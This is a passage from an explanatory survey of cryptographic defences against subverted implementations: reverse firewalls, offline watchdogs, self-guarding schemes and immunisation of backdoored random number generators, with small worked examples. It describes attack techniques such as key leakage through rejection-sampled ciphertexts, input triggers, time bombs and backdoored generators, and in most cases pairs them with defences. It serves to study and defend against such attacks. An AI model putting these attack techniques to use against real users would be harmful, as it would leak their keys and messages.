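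A subverted prover could choose its coin to leak the secret key. A firewall can prevent this by mixing its own random coin, 4, into both of the prover's messages. It replaces the first message, 9, with 9 × 2^4 = 6 (mod 23), and the second message, 6, with 6 + 4 = 10. The verifier checks that 2^10 = 6 × 18^2 (mod 23). Both sides equal 12, so the proof is still valid, and its coin is now random.

*Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020) constructs efficient firewalls for a large class of three-message interactive proofs. It covers both subverted provers and subverted verifiers. The firewalls work with systems already in use, without changes to the provers' or verifiers' software.

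In *multi-party computation*, several parties compute a joint result from their private inputs without revealing them. For example, they can find the highest bid without showing anyone the other bids. In *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen extended the 2015 results from two parties to any number, n. Their protocol protects a party even if an attacker fully controls the other n − 1 and has subverted that party's own machine, as long as the machine still does its job and sits behind a firewall.

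Each party commits to its input and to random strings that the parties generate together. It then proves at every step that it computed correctly from these values. If a firewall changes a commitment, the attached proof no longer matches it. Chakraborty and colleagues used proofs that a firewall can adapt to the changed commitment without knowing the committed value. These proofs need a public string from a trusted setup, and the parties' software has to contain this string. The protocol they started from needs no such setup. They presented their work as evidence that such firewalls are possible, and left practical versions to others.

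Firewalls were already closer to practical use in a simpler application, cleaning key generation and signing. Chakraborty and colleagues cite True2F, a system by Dauterman and others that does this, and they suggest cryptocurrency wallets as another use.

Chakraborty and others later adapted reverse firewalls to *universal composability*, a standard that requires a protocol to stay secure when it runs alongside any others. Chakraborty, Magliocco and colleagues (2024) used this approach to design a protocol that turns a shared password into a strong key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the standard to key exchange between authenticated parties in *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Key Exchange*.

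### Guarding the Signal

Signal is a hard case for a reverse firewall because its users keep generating fresh secrets throughout a conversation. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) describes how the two parties derive a new key for every message. They also attach Diffie-Hellman values to their messages and mix the results into later keys. These values give Signal its post-compromise security, but a subverted program can hide a leak in them.

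A firewall cannot simply rerandomise these values, because Signal authenticates them together with the message, and the recipient would reject the altered message. A similar problem arises in X3DH, the handshake that Signal used for years. Users upload keys to a server so that others can start a conversation with them while they are offline. They sign one of these keys, so a firewall that altered it would invalidate the signature. The two parties cannot easily exchange extra messages to fix this, since one of them may be offline.

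In *Guarding the Signal*, Dodis, Magri and colleagues (2025) presented the first secure messaging protocol that resists subversion, which they built by changing two parts of Signal.

The first is the handshake, for which they designed a version of X3DH that stays secure when one party's machine is subverted and a reverse firewall alters its messages.

The second is *continuous key agreement*, in which the parties keep exchanging messages and each exchange gives them a new shared key. It is hard to let the firewall change these messages without also letting an attacker on the network change them unnoticed. The researchers defined *continuous key agreement with tamper detection*, which lets the parties keep agreeing on keys even if an active attacker can tamper with part of the exchange. They constructed such a scheme and proved that it resists subversion when a reverse firewall is present.

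The proofs concern privacy, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. They apply only to subverted machines that still function correctly, not to those that openly break the protocol. Unlike the firewall of Bossuat and colleagues, this one shares no secrets with the users, who need to trust it no more than they trust the network.

The protocol has only constant overhead compared with Signal, so the overhead does not grow as a conversation gets longer, though it could still be significant in bytes or milliseconds. Users cannot get this protection by putting a firewall in front of the existing app, because both parties need software for the modified protocol.

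Signal has since replaced X3DH with PQXDH, a handshake designed to protect conversations from future quantum computers (Hashimoto, Katsumata and Wiggers, 2025). In October 2025 it also added a post-quantum method to its key renewal. A firewall for the current version would have to clean these new messages as well, or a subverted program could hide a leak in them. The rerandomisable key encapsulation of Duverger and colleagues might supply one of the missing parts, but it was designed for key exchange, and a messaging protocol also needs to renew its keys throughout the conversation.

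## Watchdogs that test components before use

A reverse firewall needs its own source of good randomness and works only with schemes whose messages an outsider can rerandomise. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues wanted a defence that works for any encryption scheme and needs no trusted randomness. They relied on a *watchdog*, a trusted tester that compares an implementation with its specification. They also changed how designers specify an algorithm to give the watchdog something to check, because black-box tests alone cannot expose a leak through random choices.

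### The model

Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou introduced the watchdog model in 2016. It has three stages:

1. The attacker supplies an implementation of every algorithm in the scheme, which can include key generation and the source of randomness.
2. The watchdog has the specification. It runs the implementations on inputs of its choice, then accepts or rejects them.
3. The attacker plays the usual security game for that kind of scheme, except that the honest users run the attacker's implementations.

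A scheme is *subversion-resilient* if, for every attacker, either the attacker's advantage in the third stage is negligible or the watchdog's chance of detecting the subversion in the second stage is non-negligible. This definition fits attackers who fear exposure. In *On Practical Subversion-Resilience*, Bemmann (2023) gives the example of a state that would face political repercussions, and points out that the definition does not cover attackers who do not mind getting caught. Users must also run the code the watchdog tested, which code signing can ensure.

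An *offline* watchdog tests the code once, before anyone uses it, as a certification laboratory might. An *online* watchdog also reads the users' traffic. An *omniscient* watchdog, such as the detector that Degabriele and colleagues proposed for catching input triggers, sees the users' secret keys as well. An offline watchdog requires the least trust from users, but it also has the least information.

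The definition can require one *universal* watchdog that works against every attacker, or allow a different watchdog for each. The second version is easier to satisfy but less useful, because users do not know which attacker they face and cannot run every possible watchdog. The schemes below all use a universal offline watchdog.

### What random testing can find

Suppose a deterministic component gives the wrong output on a fraction f of its inputs. If the watchdog tries n random inputs, the chance that it sees no error is

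(1 − f)^n.

| Faulty inputs | Tests | Chance that every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 0.7% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 2^128 (a single trigger) | 2^40, about a trillion | More than 99.9999% |

In the last row, the watchdog's chance of finding the trigger is about 3 × 10^−27.

If users run a component on the same kind of random inputs that the watchdog tests, a fault too rare for the watchdog to find is also too rare to matter. If a random input triggers the fault with probability f, a user who runs the component q times encounters the fault with probability at most qf. A trigger is dangerous only because the attacker can choose the input. Designers in this model therefore try to ensure that every untrusted component receives inputs from a distribution that the watchdog can sample.

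Randomised components are harder to test because they have no single correct output. The watchdog can draw two outputs and reject the component if they match. If the attacker could guess an output with probability ε, two outputs would match with probability at least ε². A generator that passes this test reliably is therefore unpredictable, but it may still be biased, for example by rejection sampling that leaks a secret.

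### Splitting an algorithm into parts

The proof that every sufficiently random algorithm can leak undetectably assumes that the algorithm is a black box that generates its own random bits. Russell and colleagues instead require the attacker to supply the algorithm in parts, such as a random number generator and a deterministic component that takes the random bits as input. The watchdog can give the deterministic component random bits and check that its output matches the specification. Because the component receives its random bits from outside in both testing and real use, it cannot distinguish the two unless it stores information from earlier calls.

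After the tests, a small piece of trusted code on the user's computer runs the parts and passes values between them, which is called *trusted amalgamation*. This requires the vendor to deliver the parts separately, so it would not protect someone who installs a closed-source browser as a single program.

Splitting off the generator is not enough on its own. Russell and colleagues describe an attack on public-key encryption of single bits, in which only the generator is subverted and the user hashes its output before using it. The generator works out in advance what the other parts will do:

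1. It picks a candidate string and hashes it.
2. It uses the result to encrypt both 0 and 1 under the user's public key.
3. It computes a secret label for each ciphertext, as in the biased-ciphertext attack.
4. It releases the candidate only if the encryption of 0 has label 0 and the encryption of 1 has label 1. About one candidate in four qualifies.

The attacker can then read every encrypted bit from its label. If the generator's outputs are 128 bits long, a watchdog that draws a billion of them has an advantage of only about 5 × 10^−20.

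To prevent this, Russell and colleagues split the generator again. Two generators run in isolation and produce the strings r₀ and r₁, and the encryption uses a single hash of both strings. Neither generator can predict this hash, because each lacks the other's string. The defence works even if both generators are copies of the same subverted program.

The proof treats the specified hash function as a *random oracle*, an idealised function that returns an independent random value for each new input. The watchdog's matching test ensures the attacker cannot predict r₀ or r₁, so neither the attacker nor the generators will have computed the hash of that pair beforehand. The hash therefore looks random to the attacker. The attacker also supplies the code for the hash function, but the watchdog can run the two generators and test that code on their outputs.

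If the generators could communicate, one of them could wait for the other's string and repeat the attack. Russell and colleagues suggest keeping them apart with software containers, secure hardware or a second computer. They note that earlier defences also depended implicitly on isolation between trusted and untrusted parts.

### Encrypting a message that may be a trigger

With this generator, any semantically secure scheme for single bits can be made subversion-resilient. The keys and random bits come from sources the watchdog can sample, and there are only two possible messages, so the watchdog can test both. Users could encrypt a longer message one bit at a time, but this would be slow.

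Encrypting the whole message at once is faster, but the attacker might choose a message that is an input trigger. Russell and colleagues prevent this with one more trusted operation, XOR (written ⊕), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The user's trusted code takes a random mask u from a pair of isolated generators, has the untrusted component encrypt m ⊕ u instead of the message m, and sends u unencrypted with the result. If the message is 1011 and the mask is 0110, the component encrypts 1101. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext to get 1101, then XORs it with the mask to recover 1011.

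An eavesdropper who sees the mask does not know the masked message. The encryption component receives a random string whatever message the attacker chooses, so a 128-bit trigger works with probability 2^−128. The mask also protects against a subverted decryption program that censors messages. Russell and colleagues imagine one that garbles the message "your cryptosystem is subverted".

They adapted the idea from research on self-correcting programs, which turns a program that is wrong on a few inputs into one that is very likely to be right on any input. Their construction was the first semantically secure public-key encryption scheme for the case where the attacker supplies every cryptographic algorithm and the user has no trusted randomness.

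### Correcting a hash function

Many systems let outsiders choose the input to a hash function, so the watchdog cannot rely on random inputs. Russell, Tang and colleagues give the example of a blockchain in *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (2024), where computers compete to find an input whose hash is below a threshold. If they all use software that returns 0 for any input ending in a secret string, whoever wrote the software can win every round.

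Their remedy, first published in 2018, combines many untrusted hash functions, h₀ to h_ℓ, with public random strings r₁ to r_ℓ. The corrected hash of x is

h₀( h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ h₂(x ⊕ r₂) ⊕ … ⊕ h_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ) ).

The strings can be public, but someone must choose them after the attacker has delivered the code. A blockchain's first block could contain them.

One masked function would not be enough. An attacker who knew r₁ could submit the trigger XORed with r₁, and the mask would turn it back into the trigger. With two functions, the attacker could program one to give wrong outputs when the first half of its input has a certain value, and the other when the second half does. The attacker could then choose an x that triggers both. With enough functions, the attacker can no longer control all the terms in the sum.

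The 2018 version used 3n + 1 functions and 3n² random bits for n-bit inputs and outputs. For n = 256, each hash takes 769 function calls, and the public random strings total 24 kilobytes.

Russell and colleagues aimed to prove that the corrected function could replace a random oracle in any larger system. In *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited*, Bhattacharyya, Nandi and Raychaudhuri (2021) found several gaps in the proof. They showed that it worked only if all the attacker's queries related to a single message, and developed a new proof technique. Bemmann and colleagues credit a later version of their paper with fixing the error. The 2024 version by Russell and colleagues also fills gaps in the original proof and establishes tighter bounds. In *Subversion Resilient Hashing*, Bhattacharyya and Nandi looked for more efficient constructions.

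Russell, Tang and Zhu (2024) extended the approach to block ciphers with the Feistel construction, which builds a cipher by applying simpler functions in many rounds. If the functions are wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, their version needs more than 337n/log(1/ε) rounds. With n = 128, ε = 2^−64 and logarithms to base 2, that is more than 674 rounds. DES, a Feistel cipher from the 1970s, has 16 rounds. The result shows that such a correction is possible, but a cipher with that many rounds would be slow.

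### Signing with an offline watchdog

A subverted signing program can reveal the secret key when it receives a trigger message. The 2016 work needed an online watchdog to prevent this. In *Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* (2019), Chow, Russell and colleagues showed that an offline watchdog is enough if the user can perform a few trusted operations.

Masking the message as in encryption, by signing u and m ⊕ u separately, would give each signing component only random strings, but it would also let an attacker forge signatures by combining parts of different ones. The signed mask u₁ from one message and the signed string m₂ ⊕ u₂ from another would form a valid signature on u₁ ⊕ m₂ ⊕ u₂, which the user never signed.

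Chow and colleagues fixed this by adding a fresh random tag to both strings, so that parts of different signatures do not match. They also labelled one string "1" and the other "2", so that an attacker cannot swap them. The method works with any existing signature scheme, but it requires signing twice and verification software that has not been subverted.

Their second scheme, in which the attacker also supplies the verification algorithm, uses *full-domain hash* signatures. The signer hashes the message and applies a secret function to the hash. The verifier reverses the secret function with a public one and checks that the result equals the hash of the message.

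The scheme uses the corrected hash function, with its random strings in the signer's public key. These strings do not exist until the attacker has delivered the code. If the attacker knew them while writing the signing component, they could compute the hash of some message in advance and make the component reveal the signing key whenever it received that hash.

An ordinary verification program outputs only yes or no, so a trigger can easily make it accept a forgery. Chow and colleagues have the untrusted component return the value it gets by reversing the signature operation, and trusted code compares that value with the hash. To get a forgery accepted, the component would have to output the correct hash, which the attacker could not have known when writing the component. The attacker might instead hide the hash and a trigger to output it in the forged signature, so the trusted code rejects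 signatures of the wrong length, which leaves no room for both.

The security of this scheme depends on the corrected hash function, so it relied on the 2018 proof that later needed repair.

### Authenticated encryption without random oracles

In authenticated encryption, the receiver's software must process whatever arrives, including forgeries that the attacker designed to trigger the subversion. In 2023, Bemmann and colleagues protected both encryption and decryption without treating any hash function as a random oracle.

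One construction starts from a *weak pseudorandom function*, whose outputs need to look random only when its inputs are random. A watchdog can easily test such a function because the watchdog and users both give it random inputs. But the function also has to handle messages chosen by an attacker, which may not be random.

A classical method by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold solves this. For four-bit messages, the secret key consists of four pairs of random strings: (A₀, A₁), (B₀, B₁), (C₀, C₁) and (D₀, D₁). Each bit of the message selects one string from a pair, so 0110 selects A₀, B₁, C₁ and D₀. If F is the weak pseudorandom function, which takes a key and an input, the result is

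F( F(A₀, B₁), F(C₁, D₀) ).

The untrusted code for F never receives the message. The trusted code uses the message only to select random strings, and the two inner calls receive those strings. If both calls work correctly, their outputs look random, so the outer call also receives random-looking inputs.

Longer messages need more levels. A 128-bit message requires 128 pairs of strings and 127 calls to F. With 128-bit strings, the key is 4 kilobytes long. If F is wrong on a fraction p of its inputs, the chance that any of q messages reaches a faulty input is at most about 127qp.

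Bemmann and colleagues used the resulting function for both authentication and encryption. To authenticate a message, the sender computes the function's output as a tag, and the receiver recomputes it and checks that the two match. To encrypt, the sender picks a random initial vector, applies the function to it and the values that follow it to get a stream of bits, and XORs this stream with the message. The receiver computes the same stream and XORs it with the ciphertext. Even if F returns a wrong value, it returns the same one on both sides, so the message still decrypts correctly.

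The sender encrypts the message and then computes a tag for the ciphertext. The receiver checks the tag before decrypting, so a forged ciphertext does not reach the decryption step. This blocks attacks like Armour and Poettering's, in which a subverted receiver leaks the key by accepting forgeries.

Several things have to remain trusted:

- the XOR operation;
- the comparison of tags;
- key generation and the source of random bits;
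- the code that selects the strings, keeps the counter and joins the parts.

Bemmann and colleagues consider XOR and comparison simple enough to trust or to build in hardware. They argue that some trusted operation is unavoidable, because otherwise the first component to receive the attacker's input could contain a trigger. The random bits could come from the pair of isolated generators described above. They left out key generation because the sender and receiver need the same key and would have to agree on it through a key-exchange protocol, which a subverted program could also attack.

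Bemmann applies a similar idea to signatures in the thesis, using a scheme by Leslie Lamport. The signer has two random secrets for each bit of the message and publishes a value computed from each secret. To sign, they reveal one secret from each pair, and the message only determines which one. Each Lamport key can safely sign only one message, so Bemmann uses a method by Naor and Yung to extend the scheme to many messages. The resulting signatures stay secure when the attacker supplies all the algorithms, and the scheme does not rely on random oracles.

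### Time bombs

These results assume that the attacker's code stores nothing between calls. Otherwise a program could follow its specification for its first billion calls and then leak keys, and an offline watchdog that stopped testing before the leaks began would not detect it. Marc Fischlin and Sogol Mazaheri called such a program a *time bomb*.

A subverted random number generator can also use memory to keep a counter, then output a pseudorandom function of that counter under a key that the attacker knows. The outputs look random and do not repeat, so they pass the matching test, but the attacker can predict every one. Using two such generators would not help, because the attacker could predict both.

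A watchdog can catch this generator by rewinding it to an earlier state and looking for a repeated output, as in Hodges and Stebila's reset test for signatures. Bemmann and colleagues therefore allow programs that store information if the watchdog can rewind them. They think no universal offline watchdog can prevent time bombs in programs it cannot rewind. Rewinding is easier for software in a virtual machine than for a sealed chip that keeps its own memory.

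### How many tests are enough

The 2016 definition counts a watchdog as successful if its chance of detecting a subversion is not negligible. That chance may still be too small to be useful. If a watchdog has a one-in-a-million chance of detecting a subversion in each run, it needs about 4.6 million runs to have a 99% chance of detecting it.

In their 2021 work on practical watchdogs, Bemmann and colleagues pointed out that testing might take longer than the attack. They also showed how a fault can be too rare for the watchdog to find but common enough to harm users. Suppose one input in a trillion is faulty. A watchdog that runs a million tests has about a one in a million chance of finding the fault, but a service that sets up a trillion connections will encounter it about once.

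Their solution was encryption that stays secure even if many of its inputs are faulty. They built it from key encapsulation. In the simplest version, the receiver generates 128 key pairs with the same untrusted software. The sender uses each public key to send a separate random key, and trusted code XORs the 128 random keys into a final key, which is secret as long as at least one of them is.

If at most half of the software's possible random inputs are faulty, the chance that all 128 runs use a faulty one is at most 2^−128. If more than half are faulty, a watchdog that runs 128 tests misses the subversion with probability below 2^−128. The watchdog therefore needs only 128 tests, whatever fraction of the inputs the attacker makes faulty.

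The drawback is that public keys and ciphertexts become 128 times as long. More testing can reduce the increase. With eight key pairs and a million tests, the chance that a subversion passes every test and then spoils all eight runs is below 2^−140. Bemmann and colleagues also designed a random number generator that a watchdog can check with a fixed number of tests.

In their scheme, trusted code XORs the message with the final key. The untrusted software never sees the message, so a particular message cannot trigger malicious behavior, but the message cannot be longer than the key. The 2021 paper later needed a correction. Bemmann's thesis includes the corrected version, which still needs only linear testing time. Bemmann writes there that the constructions need further improvement before large-scale use.

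## Self-guarding schemes that rely on a clean start

An offline watchdog tests one version of a program, so users need new tests after every update. In *Self-Guarding Cryptographic Protocols against Algorithm Substitution Attacks*, Fischlin and Mazaheri (2018) proposed a defence for users whose software worked properly at first but was subverted later. Users collect some of the software's outputs, called *samples*, before the subversion and later use them to clean the outputs of the subverted version. Such a scheme is *self-guarding* because it needs no outside device or tester.

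### The clean-start assumption

The subversion may arrive in an update, or it may be in the program from the start and become active only later, through an input trigger or a time bomb. *Cryptographic Primitives that Resist Backdooring and Subversion* (Mazaheri, 2020) gives two examples of harmful changes to working software. Somebody altered the code of Juniper's routers in 2012, three years before the company announced it. Heartbleed, a bug that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, entered the OpenSSL library in 2011 and went unnoticed for more than two years. Heartbleed may have been an accident, but an attacker could introduce a flaw the same way.

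The formal definition is a game with two phases. In the first, the user generates keys and samples with honest software. The attacker then sees the public key, if there is one, and supplies a replacement program, which may store information between calls. In the second phase, the attacker plays the ordinary security game for that kind of scheme. The scheme is self-guarding if the attacker does at most negligibly better against a user who runs the replacement than against one who still runs the honest program. The game has no tester, so a scheme cannot count as secure merely because somebody could have detected the subversion. Definitions based on detection allow this, which Mazaheri considers a weakness.

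A user with honest software could trivially defeat the attacker by keeping a copy and ignoring the replacement. Fischlin and Mazaheri therefore allow the trusted code to perform only basic operations, such as XOR, and leave the cryptography to the untrusted program. Refusing an update is sometimes a real alternative, but the user then misses its security fixes. Refusing the update also does not help against delayed activation, because the old copy already contains the trigger.

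### Masking a message before encryption

The scheme for public-key encryption needs a *homomorphic* property, which means that anyone can compute with encrypted messages without decrypting them. ElGamal encryption has this property because multiplying two ciphertexts, number by number, gives an encryption of the product of their messages, and dividing them gives an encryption of the quotient.

The earlier example, with arithmetic modulo 23, base 2 and public key 18, shows how the scheme works:

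1. In the clean phase, trusted code picks a random mask, say 2, and has the honest program encrypt it. With coin 7, the ciphertext is (13, 12). The code stores the mask and its ciphertext as one sample.
2. Later, the user wants to send the message 3. The trusted code multiplies it by the mask and gives the result, 6, to the program.
3. The program, now subverted, encrypts 6 with coin 5, which the attacker chose. It returns (9, 18).
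4. The trusted code divides this pair by the stored ciphertext, which gives (6, 13). It sends the result and deletes the sample.

The receiver decrypts (6, 13) as usual and gets 6 / 2 = 3. The reverse firewall forwarded the same pair, because dividing by the stored ciphertext also changes the coin, from 5 to 5 − 7 = 9 (mod 11). The attacker knows the 5 but not the 7, which the honest program picked at random in the clean phase.

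The subverted program could stop encrypting and reveal the number it received, which is 6. Each of the 11 possible messages could have produced that number, because the mask was equally likely to be any of the 11 powers of 2. To recover the message, the attacker would have to learn the mask from its ciphertext, which an honest program made. Fischlin and Mazaheri turned this into a proof by imagining that the stored ciphertext contained an unrelated random number instead of the mask. Nothing the attacker sees would then depend on the message, and an attacker who noticed the replacement would have broken honest encryption.

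The idea comes from the masks that Russell and colleagues used with a watchdog, but they sent the mask unencrypted. Doing so would be unsafe here, because no one has tested the program, and it could send the masked message unencrypted too.

For ElGamal, Mazaheri counts two multiplications and an inversion to remove the mask. The receiver's software does not change. The trusted code does not check whether the program returned a valid ciphertext, so if the program returns nonsense, the message stays secret but the receiver cannot read it.

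### Masking the ciphertext in symmetric encryption

In public-key encryption, the message is the only secret that the encryption program receives. A symmetric encryption program also has the user's key and could hide it in the ciphertext, so masking the message is not enough. Fischlin and Mazaheri mask the program's output instead.

In the clean phase, the user has the honest program encrypt long random strings, and stores each string with its ciphertext. To send a message, the user

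1. has the untrusted program encrypt it;
2. pads the result to a fixed length and XORs it with one of the stored strings;
3. sends this together with the stored ciphertext of that string.

The receiver decrypts the stored ciphertext to get the string, removes it with XOR, and decrypts what remains. Even if the program returned the key, an eavesdropper would see only the key XORed with a random string used once, and the result is random. The biased-ciphertext attack fails for the same reason.

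The stored string has to be longer than the ciphertext it covers. If encryption adds a 128-bit initialization vector, a string of 1,024 bits can protect a message of at most 895 bits. The sender transmits 2,176 bits for that message instead of 1,023. The receiver needs new software and has to decrypt twice.

The proof assumes that the subverted program's outputs have the usual format. A program designed to fail on some messages could still leak a little through its failures, since it has access to both the message and the key.

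### What reusing a sample costs

Both encryption schemes use up one sample per message and stop working when the samples run out. Suppose the user in the ElGamal example kept the mask 2 and used it again for the message 4. The program would encrypt 8, again with coin 5, and return (9, 1). Dividing by the stored ciphertext gives (6, 2). An eavesdropper who has both transmissions, (6, 13) and (6, 2), can divide 13 by 2 modulo 23 to get 18, which is the ratio of the messages 3 and 4. Anyone who knows this ratio and can guess one message can compute the other.

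Reusing a string is worse in the symmetric scheme. XORing two transmissions that used the same string cancels the string and leaves the XOR of the program's two outputs. A program that remembered its first output could leak the user's whole key through a single reused string, by choosing its second output so that this XOR equals the key encrypted under the subversion key.

Users therefore have to collect all the samples they will need before the subversion begins, without knowing when that will be. With 2,048-bit numbers, an ElGamal sample takes 768 bytes, so a million messages would need about 768 megabytes. The subverted program must not be able to read the stored samples. Mazaheri argues that stealing them would require attacking each user individually, which is much harder on a large scale than distributing one subverted program.

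The trusted code could instead rerandomise old samples, as a reverse firewall does with messages, so that it never runs out of samples. Mazaheri rejects this because the user would in effect be writing their own encryption algorithm, and the trusted code is supposed to be simpler than that.

### Signatures that test the program as it runs

A signature cannot be masked in the same way, because verifiers must accept it. Fischlin and Mazaheri's signature scheme instead uses its samples as hidden tests. The underlying signature scheme must be deterministic, so that each message has one correct signature to compare with.

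In the clean phase, the user generates 128 key pairs, picks a random string for each, and stores the string with its honest signature. To sign a message later, the trusted code has the program sign two inputs under each key. One is the stored string, and the other is that string XORed with the message and the stored signature. Both inputs look random, and the code submits them in random order. If the new signature on the stored string differs from the stored one, the code permanently stops signing.

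A program that returns one wrong signature under a particular key has a 50% chance of getting caught. A valid signature needs correct parts under all 128 keys, so learning only some of them doesn't help the attacker. The chance of cheating under every key without detection is 2^−128. Including the stored signature in the second input prevents the attacker from forging a signature by recombining parts of genuine ones.

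These samples never run out, but the guarantee holds only if the subverted program stores nothing between calls. A program that kept such data could detect the strings that come up every time and produce subverted signatures only for the others. The scheme also needs honest verification software and, unlike the encryption schemes, fresh random bits after the clean phase to set the order of the requests. Signing each message takes 256 calls to the signing program, and with 32-byte message hashes and 64-byte signatures, the complete signature is 28 kilobytes long.

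### Devices swapped in the post

A clean start is easier to justify for some hardware. A *physical unclonable function*, or PUF, is a device whose response to each input depends on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy. Alice can measure her device's response to a random input, then post the device to Bob. Once he confirms that he has it, she tells him the input over a channel that nobody can tamper with, and both derive a key from the response. Anyone who intercepted the device in transit would not have known which input to try. A watchdog could do little here, because no specification gives the correct responses.

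However, an attacker could replace the device in transit with one that contains the original. Mazaheri describes how this breaks an earlier protocol by van Dijk and Rührmair, in which Bob tests the device on one input and derives the key from another. The replacement returns either the original's response or a string of zeros, with equal probability. One time in four, it passes the test and then gives Bob an all-zero key.

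Fischlin and Mazaheri's protocol derives the test and the key from the same response, which Alice measured while she still had the genuine device. For 128-bit security, the response is 640 bits long, and the two sides hash it into two check values and a key. A replacement device that alters any part of the response will almost certainly fail the checks. If the two sides cut the response into pieces instead of hashing it, a replacement could return the correct pieces for the checks and a false one for the key. Each key uses up one measured response.

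### A universal self-guarder

Each of the 2018 schemes protects one kind of cryptography, and the encryption schemes need a new clean phase when their samples run out. *Self-Guarding Arbitrary Cryptographic Primitives and 2PC Protocols* (Friolo, Reale and Venturi, 2026) removed both restrictions. Its self-guarder wraps the user's implementation and works for any cryptographic primitive, for an unlimited number of executions after one trusted setup. It also works for any protocol in which two parties compute a joint result from private inputs. The self-guarder stops a subverted implementation from leaking the user's data. It also preserves the correct function of the genuine implementation, which the 2018 encryption schemes did not guarantee.

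The wrapper relies on *verifiable computation*, which Buchmann, Demirel and colleagues describe in *Overview of Verifiable Computing Techniques Providing Private and Public Verification* as a set of methods for delegating a computation to someone else and then verifying the outcome. Some results are easy to check without these methods. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Most computations have no such shortcut, so the machine that does the work also produces a proof that it ran the agreed program on the agreed input. Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating a long computation.

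Mazaheri compared self-guarding with verifiable computation in 2020, noting that the first aims to restore security and the second to ensure correct results. Friolo and colleagues connect the two through a compiler that makes an implementation's computations verifiable. The possibly subverted program takes the place of the untrusted machine, and a wrapper can discard any output without a valid proof. A mask protects only one message, so a user can run out of masks, but in many verifiable computation systems the same verification key can check any number of proofs.

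For randomised algorithms, the check has to cover the program's random coins as well as the validity of its output, because a proof of validity alone would not stop the biased-ciphertext attack. For example, the coins can be derived from a secret chosen during the clean phase, so that each input has only one correct output. The proof must stay on the user's machine, since a subverted program could hide a leak in it.

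Users still have to trust the setup and the wrapper. Code that verifies proofs is cryptographic software, much more complex than an XOR, so the trusted part may be considerably larger than in the 2018 schemes. The guarantee for two-party protocols is weaker than universal composability because it applies in the *stand-alone* setting, where a protocol runs in isolation. The proofs are likely to account for most of the running overhead. In verifiable computation generally, verifying a proof takes little computation, but setup can take a lot, and producing a proof takes far more than computing the answer alone.

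### What each defence has to trust

The table compares the basic version of each defence.

| | Reverse firewall | Offline watchdog | Self-guarding scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be honest | At least one firewall, for every message | The tester, before use | The original software, during the clean phase |
| Trusted code on the user's machine | None | Code that joins the tested parts | Code that stores and applies samples, or checks proofs |
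| Main gap | The machine and all firewalls are malicious | The program stores information and the tester cannot rewind it | The program leaked from the start, or someone stole the samples |

Mazaheri judged self-guarding better than reverse firewalls for symmetric encryption and hardware devices, but worse for other kinds of cryptography. The comparison predates the universal self-guarder.

Users cannot confirm a clean start by black-box testing alone. If the original program was already running the biased-ciphertext attack, the samples collected from it could leak the key. A clean start is most plausible when users have a specific reason to trust the earlier version, for example if independent experts built and reviewed it before a new owner took over the vendor.

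## Protecting random number generators and public parameters

A watchdog would approve a correct implementation of Dual EC because the back door is in the specification. Random number generators and published constants therefore need their own defences. Almost all other cryptography depends on them. An attacker who can predict a generator's output can predict the keys made from it, which makes even a scheme with unique ciphertexts insecure.

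### Generators that only their designer can predict

In *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues (2015) described a backdoored generator as one whose designer publishes a parameter and keeps a matching secret. The output looks random to anyone who has only the parameter, but the designer can use the secret to predict it.

Their simplest example works like ElGamal encryption. With the same small numbers as before, modulo 23, the designer keeps the secret 6 and publishes 2^6 = 18. From a state s, the generator outputs 2^s and moves to the state 18^s. If s is 5, it outputs 9 and its next state is 3. The designer can compute that state from the output, as 9^6 = 3, and then work out all later outputs. Anyone else would have to compute 18^s from 2^s and 18, which is infeasible with numbers of realistic size. If the designer also encodes the numbers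 suitably as bits, the output has none of Dual EC's measurable bias.

Dodis and colleagues proved that any backdoored generator can serve as a public-key encryption scheme. The sender encrypts a 1 as the generator's output from a random state and a 0 as a random string of the same length, and only the designer can tell the two apart. This may explain why nobody has reported a backdoored generator made only of symmetric components, such as block ciphers. Public-key operations are also slow, so a back door might show up in the running time. Bemmann and colleagues cite a similar argument by Fischlin, Janson and Mazaheri about backdoored pseudorandom functions.

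Many generators regularly mix fresh randomness into their state, which should stop an attacker who knows an earlier state from predicting later output. But *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) constructs generators with a back door that lets an attacker recover earlier outputs from a single later one, even across several of these refreshes.

### Immunising the output

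The best response is to use a different generator, but users may not have that choice if the generator is part of a chip or a proprietary program, or if a standard requires it. *Immunisation* keeps the generator and passes its output through a function that removes the attacker's advantage.

Hashing a generator's output hides the raw output from the attacker, but whether this works as a defense depends on what the attacker knew when designing the generator. Dodis and colleagues considered functions that use a random string, called the salt, and distinguished three cases.

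| Case | When the attacker learns the salt | What works | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Before designing the generator | Nothing | Every function, even an ideal hash |
| Semi-private | After designing the generator | A hash of the output and the salt | A block cipher with the salt as its key |
| Private | Never | A pseudorandom function with the salt as its key | XOR with the salt |

In the public case, the attacker can design the generator around the function. If the attacker knows that users will hash every output, the generator can encrypt a future state under the attacker's public key and leak the ciphertext by rejection sampling, releasing only outputs whose hash begins with the next bit of the ciphertext. For a 512-bit ciphertext, the attacker collects 512 hashed outputs, reads the first bit of each, and decrypts the result. The generator then switches to that state, so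 the attacker can predict everything that follows. Nobody else notices, because the ciphertext's bits look random. Shortening the hash does not help, since the attacker needs only one bit of it.

This trick fails in the semi-private case because the generator cannot compute the salted hash of its candidate outputs. With a 128-bit salt, it would have to guess one of 2^128 values.

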